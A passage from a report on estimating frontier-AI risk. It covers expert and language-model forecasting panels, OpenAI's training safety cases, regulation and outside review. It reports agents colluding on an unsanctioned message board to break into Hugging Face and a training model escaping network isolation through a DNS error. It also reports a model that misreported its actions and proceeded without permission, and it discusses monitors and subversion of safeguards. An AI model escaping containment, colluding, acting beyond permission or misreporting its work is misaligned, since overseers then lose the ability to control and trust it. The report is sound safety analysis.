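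In the study's scenario, criminals who have broken into a large company's systems have a 25% chance of successfully deploying malware without AI. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated what that chance would be if the task were the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve.

The team ranked the tasks by the time the fastest human team had needed, from 7 to 330 minutes. Experts worked through them in that order, with 15 minutes for each: seven and a half to read about the task and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. They worked in two groups, because in larger groups some people's opinions tend to get lost. The team put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in both. The final estimates were as follows:

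| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find hidden text in a malicious script | 7 min | 28, 29, 28, 28% | 25.5, 30, 25.5% | 28% |
| Exploit a memory error in a network program | 42 min | 45, 41, 35, 45% | 27, 28, 28% | 36% |
| Get round a filter on Python commands | 123 min | 40, 32, 45% | 30, 30% | 35% |
| Escape from a restricted Python environment | 244 min | 60, 55, 60% | 33, 33% | 48% |
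| Get past a web firewall and run commands | 330 min | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% | 58% |

The two groups nearly agreed about the easiest task, but their averages were 34 percentage points apart on the hardest. For a model that could solve the hardest task, Murray's team report a range of 40–65%. The five individual estimates from the workshop average 58%, but all of them lie outside that range. Two are 38%, and the other three are 70% or more.

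Members of Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve such hard problems. They also thought the harder tasks were close to real malware development. Members of Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems. They added that few people know how to build good tools around a language model. One Group B member admitted that they could not have solved the fourth task in four hours, but still put the criminals' chance at only 33%.

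The disagreement was therefore about what the benchmark measures, and more data on models' scores would not have settled it. Murray's team use the term "inference gap" for the difference between what an evaluation measures and the real-world ability or harm people use it to judge. They conclude that more capture-the-flag tasks will not close this gap, and they recommend experiments that measure uplift directly, combinations of tests with different weaknesses, and research into why experts disagree about a test's validity.

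The effect of the discussions is hard to judge. On the first task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the group talked, perhaps because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding. On the fourth, a member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, towards two colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%. On the fifth, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to give less weight to the task's difficulty and more to whether it resembled a real network. Estimates converged within each group, but the two groups stayed far apart. The groups' private first estimates already differed on the second task, so either their members had different views from the start or the earlier discussion had influenced them.

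Some answers were also inconsistent. A model whose hardest task takes people 123 minutes can, by assumption, solve the 42-minute task too, so it should be at least as useful to criminals. Yet two members of Group A gave this model a lower probability. One of them considered the longer task tedious rather than creative, and another member suspected that human solving time was a misleading guide to difficulty. Their doubts may be justified, but they were not answering the question the team had asked. Some estimates also rested on little technical analysis. One expert gave 60% for the fourth task without fully understanding it, writing that it "pattern-matches as very impressive to me".

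Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and time was short. Some participants felt that the order of the tasks pushed them to raise their estimate with each one. Participants also asked how well the company defends itself, how long the criminals have, how good they are at using AI, and whether the model can solve the task every time or only once. The team found that experts had assumed different answers to these questions. A more detailed scenario would remove this source of disagreement, but it would not settle the dispute about whether puzzles resemble crime.

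The top Cybench score in Anterola's 2026 paper is about 93%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024, so the best models now score in the range where the experts disagreed most. A developer who applied the workshop's results to the best model would have to choose between estimates of 38% and more than 70%, or report an average that hides the disagreement.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a larger study, in which people linked benchmark results directly to the chance of a catastrophe. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) estimated the chance that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates under 13 assumptions about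 what AI could do, and under assumptions about countermeasures.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but companies protect their models against misuse and the law makes suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

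A safety case needs numbers like this to determine how much a test result should change the estimated risk. They can also be used to check whether an expert's answers are consistent. If q is the chance that AI will match the virologists in time, an expert's overall estimate must be at least q × 1.5%. With an overall estimate of 0.3%, q can be at most 20%. This limit holds for an individual expert who gave both figures, but only approximately for medians. The experts thought the result unlikely in the near future, which is consistent with the limit.

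Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested the models of the time and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants were therefore wrong by at least five years about the only part of their answer that anyone could check quickly.

By the experts' estimates, the yearly risk should then have risen to about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The panels had different members, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. One possible explanation is that experts find a benchmark result more alarming in a hypothetical question than after a model has achieved it.

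The second panel had a more direct test. Its 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked with or without AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

| Novices who complete all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
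|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, gave the least accurate success rates, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. The virologists' estimates of how much AI helps look better. Their medians imply that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters, and the trial's own estimate across individual tasks was 1.4. The virologists misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner. An analyst who wants to weight experts by their accuracy therefore has to decide which quantity to score them on.

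Experts in the two studies also erred in opposite directions. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory, so an analyst can't correct for both errors by making every estimate more pessimistic.

A quarter of the panel put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. After 65 of the members had learned the trial's results and seen each other's forecasts, their estimates were much closer together and the median had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, Parry and colleagues found a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. Choosing experts by their record, as Cooke recommends, would have lowered the estimate by 40–50%. That is a small change compared with the original disagreement,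 and nobody knows whether it would have made the estimate more accurate.

### Language models as the panel

Murray and colleagues report that elicitation for a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough to take part. Several teams have therefore tried using language models as the experts.

Barrett and colleagues built a panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, received a summary of the panel's answers, and estimated again. This stopped once the answers' standard deviation fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions were posted after the model's training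 data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test.

The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Barrett's team attribute this to its less extreme probabilities. But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose that 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. Another says 90% for 40 of the events, of which 34 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. She is slightly overconfident but far more informative. She therefore has a better (lower) Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, at 0.106 compared with 0.24 for the first forecaster.

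Barrett's team then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave a probability of 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model could hide its abilities even through fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between four and seven percentage points. The team regard this repeatability as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements vary a great deal.

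Repeatable answers can still be wrong. If someone averages k runs of a panel, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance / k,

where bias is the difference between the panel's long-run average and the true value. Suppose the true probability is 30% and the panel's answers average 70%, with a standard deviation of five points. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance from 25 to 2.5 but leaves the squared bias of 1,600 untouched. The small spread that Barrett's team found is evidence about the variance only.

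The test on Metaculus questions provides some evidence about bias, but those questions had clear outcomes and dates, which a defeater such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" lacks. The defeater's probability must also depend on the company, and the template describes a hypothetical one, so there was no correct probability for the panel to estimate. The weighting was also doubtful, because Barrett's team gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds, so one that ignored every argument would have had the most influence. Cooke instead gives more weight to experts who have been right.

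For the ransomware scenario in their nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues compared estimates from cybersecurity experts with estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with five different expert profiles. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates under the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading a discussion between rounds. Each expert had to consider ten quantities at five levels of AI capability.

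The model panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These quantities are multiplied to estimate harm, so if two of them are each 70% lower, the estimated harm is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times as large, an elevenfold difference. The close agreement on probabilities may partly be because both panels started from the same baseline figures and a probability cannot exceed 100%.

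The human answers were an imperfect standard for comparison. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. The model panel's expressions of uncertainty were even less consistent. For some quantities, its estimates of how much AI would help attackers were also lower for a more capable AI.

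In a more demanding test in 2026, Lorenz and Fritz removed one AI system's score from the published results of a hacking benchmark and asked a panel of language models to predict it from the other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other systems' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, so the panels were using what they knew about particular AI models.

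The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true score fell inside the range they considered plausible only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Giving the copies different personalities added little variety. Two personalities on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of the panel's views. The same personality on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. A panel of fifty personalities on one model may therefore be closer to a single expert than to fifty independent ones.

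Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the Cybench workshop with model panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by five points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This shows that a model can reason like one group of experts, but not that Group A was right. Models' successful predictions of benchmark scores don't show that either, because they concern what other models will do in a test, while Groups A and B disagreed about what test results mean for crime.

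Model panels are more convincing as a way to find badly worded questions, and they cost less to rerun than human panels. In a repeat of the ransomware study, both panels gave surprisingly low figures for the damage per attack. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those victims pay $550,000. The question was meant to be about the second figure, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median.

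Jackson and colleagues raise a further problem that is specific to AI safety. A developer would be using language models to estimate how dangerous language models are. As the models become more capable, they may recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased or even strategic answers. Because human experts are so scarce, Jackson's team do not want to rule out model panels, but they recommend combining the panels with human oversight and checking them against independent data.

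### Which estimates anyone can check

Experts and model panels can earn a track record only on questions that someone eventually answers. The quantities in an AI safety case differ greatly in this respect:

| Quantity | How soon someone can check it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score on a benchmark, or the date of a given score | Within months or a few years | Model panels came within about 5 points; human experts were at least five years out on the virology test |
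| The result of an uplift trial | Within months, at high cost | The median forecast was 27% and the result 5.2% |
| The number of ordinary cyberattacks and the losses from them | Within a year or two, but only roughly, because reports are incomplete and disagree | Human and model panels disagree most on these quantities |
| A criminal's chance of completing one step of an attack with a given model | Only through experiments that imitate the step | Two groups of experts gave 38% and 72% |
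| The yearly chance of a catastrophe | Not within any useful period | Estimates range from 0.005% or less to 1% or more |

The last row follows from arithmetic. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the first expert by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. It would take almost 250 such years to favour the first expert by a factor of 20, while a single epidemic would favour the second by a factor of five.

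The most promising estimate to improve is the chance of completing one step of an attack, because experiments can replace some of the guesswork. Researchers could give novices the same malware task with and without an AI model and score experts' predictions of the results, as Parry and colleagues did for laboratory work. The results would serve as calibration questions in Cooke's sense and resemble the real question far more closely than police statistics do. They would still not show how real criminals behave or how well companies defend themselves.

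No one knows whether accuracy on these questions carries over to estimates of rare disasters. A good record on the most similar questions that can be checked lends only modest support to an expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, though a poor one is a good reason to distrust it. After learning the first trial's results, the forecasters in Parry's study predicted that 7% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Researchers could score these predictions by repeating the trial.

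## How developers and governments use this evidence to decide

Companies and governments have to decide about a model long before anyone can score such predictions. OpenAI's decisions up to December 2026 are the best documented, because several accidents that year led the company to explain how it makes them. The most serious accident happened in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

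### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match when new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

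Feakins and colleagues had complained that AI safety cases start from a finished model. OpenAI's guidelines start earlier, and much of the evidence they call for is about training. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for loopholes, and the software that grades the model's work penalises it for exploiting them. The graders must not see the model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions there. Red teams use partly trained versions of the model to attack the isolated environments (sandboxes) meant to contain it. Monitors watch for misbehaviour, and the developer stores transcripts where nobody can edit them.

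The clearest numerical requirement is that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit above which work may not continue. Like any benchmark score, the measured rate has sampling error. If the limit is 10% and the model recognises the test in 8 of 100 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. The developer therefore also needs a rule for whether the estimate or the top of the interval must be below the limit.

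*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers at OpenAI review the safety case for a training run, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run are also accountable for the safety case and for the response to any accident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

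The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that veto power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would provide more data for safety cases, since blocked attempts are probably more common than successful ones.

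On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages in a model's life, with a safety review before each move to the next:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sandboxes without live internet access | Sandboxes and monitoring, because the model's alignment is least certain |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Alignment, controls on the whole system and live monitoring |
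| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and controls on the whole system |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI writes only that the group and the committee "may" become involved in the stage reviews.

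Several published numbers describe how fast the safeguards work. A system called Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The pause could therefore come about an hour after the concern arises. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

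These times, which engineers can check with drills, would support a claim like the one in Barrett's example, that a developer takes its model offline within a day. But they are measured from when a monitor detects something, so they don't help with attacks that the monitors miss.

Claims about containment have proved less reliable. OpenAI hardened and red-teamed its research environments in August. On 20 September, a model in training still got past the network isolation through a configuration error in DNS (the system that turns internet names into addresses) and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. In early September, it could have cited the red-teaming in good faith as evidence for the false claim that its models could not reach the internet.

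### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

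OpenAI could decide this by comparing two models on its alignment tests, where the newer one did worse, without estimating harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some support for such comparisons. It describes a study of how models behave in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests exaggerated how often they would misbehave. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. The scores were therefore a fair guide to which model behaved better. They were a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave, which a developer would need to know to claim that it ignores fewer than 1% of warnings.

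Comparing each model only with the last one also lets standards slip. Suppose the tests can detect a doubling in the rate of misbehaviour but nothing smaller. Five successive models could each misbehave 1.5 times as often as the one before without failing a comparison, and the fifth would misbehave 7.6 times as often as the original. A fixed limit would prevent this, but someone would have to justify where to set it.

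The cancellation is also weak evidence about what OpenAI would do under commercial pressure. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users. A company already has commercial reasons to hold back an assistant that misleads its customers. A model that customers love but that might help criminals would be a harder case.

OpenAI faced something closer to that in August, when preliminary evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's framework. After this and the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. OpenAI said it kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Doubt was enough reason to wait, so the company did not have to show that the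 danger was real. Rough evidence can justify a pause much more easily than it can justify going ahead, which is the decision a safety case has to support.

### What one company's framework rests on

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI wrote it to meet Californian and European law. It is a policy for many models rather than a safety case for one, but a safety case written under it would have the same main supports:

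| Support | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, compared with performance levels set in advance | Measured result | The choice of tests and levels |
| Monitoring after release, and investigations of incidents | Measured result | What the monitors can detect |
| Red-teaming by human experts, to check the automated results | Measured result and expert judgement | The red team's skill and effort |
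| Estimates of the severity and probability of harm | Expert judgement | A risk model and its inputs |
| The decision about which tier of risk a model has reached | Expert judgement | All the evidence above |
| Safety margins | Policy commitment | A judgement about how large they should be |
| A promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high | Policy commitment | A definition of "too high" |
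| A written justification, with the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Policy commitment | Someone noticing that the conditions have changed |

Measured results inform the decision about tiers, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but the tier definitions contain no probabilities. For example, a model reaches the highest cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two reviewers with the same test results could disagree about how many systems are enough.

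OpenAI uses low scores on some of its automated tests to help rule out a dangerous capability, but does not treat high scores as proof that a model has one. This makes sense for tests that are easier than the real activity, but the best models may soon pass those. OpenAI also treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, and assumes that a model has crossed a threshold unless OpenAI can rule this out. These last two rules are policy commitments, and they make the framework cautious to a greater degree than any of the measurements do.

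The loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory. For harmful manipulation OpenAI has no worked-out tiers and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

Anthropic also states its conclusions in words. Its pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and moderately confident that the model could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. As in DeepMind's scheming case, the two claims are not independent, because both could be wrong if the model were skilled enough to hide its goals in tests.

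Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which it also defines in words. Since September 2025, DeepMind has reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels. It has extended the practice to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes DeepMind's rule that corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model sets off an early warning. It also quotes Anthropic's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". All three companies therefore measure capabilities, describe the limits in words and let their own committees decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three also set conditions for halting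 development and say they intend to explore outside oversight.

### What the law asks for

Regulators have so far let developers choose whether to estimate risk in numbers. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but these estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a single word, such as "moderate", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros.

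Signatories must also set criteria for accepting a risk. They define tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be "measurable", and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's framework uses much of this language, but it is up to the European Commission to decide whether its phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" is measurable.

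California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, with thresholds they choose themselves. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For probability, it specifies only a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer that estimated the yearly chance at one in a million would probably call it immaterial, and could hardly do so at 1%, but the law does not set a limit between them.

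Britain has no equivalent law. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which lists ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards. The first, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, is "missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds". Another is that nobody has to produce an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

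The committee would instead have ministers decide which risks society should accept. Ministers would still have to choose whether to express the limit as a number or in words. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims and delay or ban a release. Developers would have to support their claims with evidence, and would need a new assessment after any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use. Goemans and colleagues also wanted someone outside the safety case to decide what is acceptable.

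ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that developers currently work with AISI voluntarily, and that British regulators have no power to test a model before its release or to block that release. OpenAI has called for international standards, which it argues could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

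### Numerical limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Other industries do have numerical limits, although they measure different things:

| Where | Event | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Certification guidance for large aircraft | One type of failure that would cause a catastrophe | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| American nuclear reactors, the NRC's benchmark | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
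| British nuclear sites, the regulator's target | An accident that kills 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an aim of 1 in 10 million |
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch for AI | An event that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million a year |
| California's SB 53 | An incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage | None given |

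At the aviation limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. Engineers can check mechanical and electrical parts against that limit because they have records of how often the parts fail. For software, regulators accept a prescribed level of rigour in development instead.

Nuclear regulators also work with considerable uncertainty. The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents put the yearly chance of core damage from internal faults at the Surry plant in Virginia between about 7 and 130 in a million (a 90% range). The benchmark of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, is near the top of that range. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of about 20 can therefore still be useful to a regulator.

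Estimates for AI are much less certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel, the middle half of the answers about a catastrophic outbreak spanned a factor of 200. In the first panel, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI could help non-experts make influenza virus but that countermeasures were in place. Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it suggests that AI would add a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl's sketch, which applies to much smaller disasters. If the estimate of added risk were 200 times too high, the true figure would still be 50 times the limit.

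A developer could reply that its own model accounts for only a small part of that risk, or that the forecasts are worthless. A critic could reply that no company should release such a model. The numbers can't show which of them is right, because the dispute is about whether to believe the forecasts at all.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which developers use limits on risk to help them choose limits on capability, and base their decisions mainly on the capability limits until risk estimates become more reliable. In the malware example from Murray's pilot study, losses were $60 million a year without AI, when criminals had a 25% chance of deploying their malware. If the risk limit is $90 million a year and nothing else changes, that chance must stay below 37.5%. According to Group A at the Cybench workshop, a model passes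 that point once it can solve the 42-minute task, but according to Group B, it must be able to solve the hardest task. The experts' disagreement would then affect the choice of capability limit instead of appearing in the risk estimate, so a reader of the company's policy would no longer see it.

OpenAI now proposes limits with no estimate of harm behind them. According to the Greek trade publication InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross one. They would base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

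perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ],

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

A laboratory can measure how well a model predicts text very precisely, because a test text can contain millions of tokens. But it is even harder to infer a model's capacity for harm from this measure than to infer its capacity for crime from hacking puzzles. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the safeguards to focus on whether people can still monitor the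 models. It finds that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable.

### Developers who argue for their own systems

A precise limit is of little use if the people measuring against it want a particular answer. The standard warning is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 to a fire that killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared its safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the document was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. He thought a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

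Haddon-Cave traced the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the people who wrote the safety case were documenting what they already believed. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified, and the review found that the company had not told its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signalled its agreement without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave recommended the name "risk case" to remind writers to look for risks.

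The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the method itself is the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. In a traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead ask how the system could cause harm. By that standard, searching for tasks that a model fails, as the cyber template does, is a poor way to start.

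AI companies have strong reasons to want a favourable answer. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and argued in the Atlantic that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants laboratories to have the layered protection of a nuclear plant and does not think new laws will be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. Former employees also told the Commons committee that commercial pressure, contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns.

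Supporters of safety cases reply that outside reviewers should look for defeaters, and that a clear argument gives them something to challenge. Leveson's objection is weaker when reviewers are trying to find flaws in the document. But the Nimrod safety case had an outside adviser who did not read the reports. Outside review answers the objection only if reviewers have enough time and access and do not depend on the developer's goodwill.

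### What outside reviewers have found

Outsiders have so far reviewed only a few AI safety cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025. It agreed with the overall verdict but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. The 2026 review of DeepMind's scheming case found counterexamples to a basic assumption and only weak support for the claims about real use.

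METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A risk estimate that treated the agents as independent would have been badly wrong.

In both reviews and in the investigation, the main problems lay in the assumptions around the measurements, as they did in the cyber template.

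In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

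- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and the monitors have found nothing. Her estimate should fall to about 2% if the monitors would catch 90% of models that had tried it, but only to about 15% if they would catch 30%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested the monitors. Apollo plans to assess both claims.

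Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

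Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
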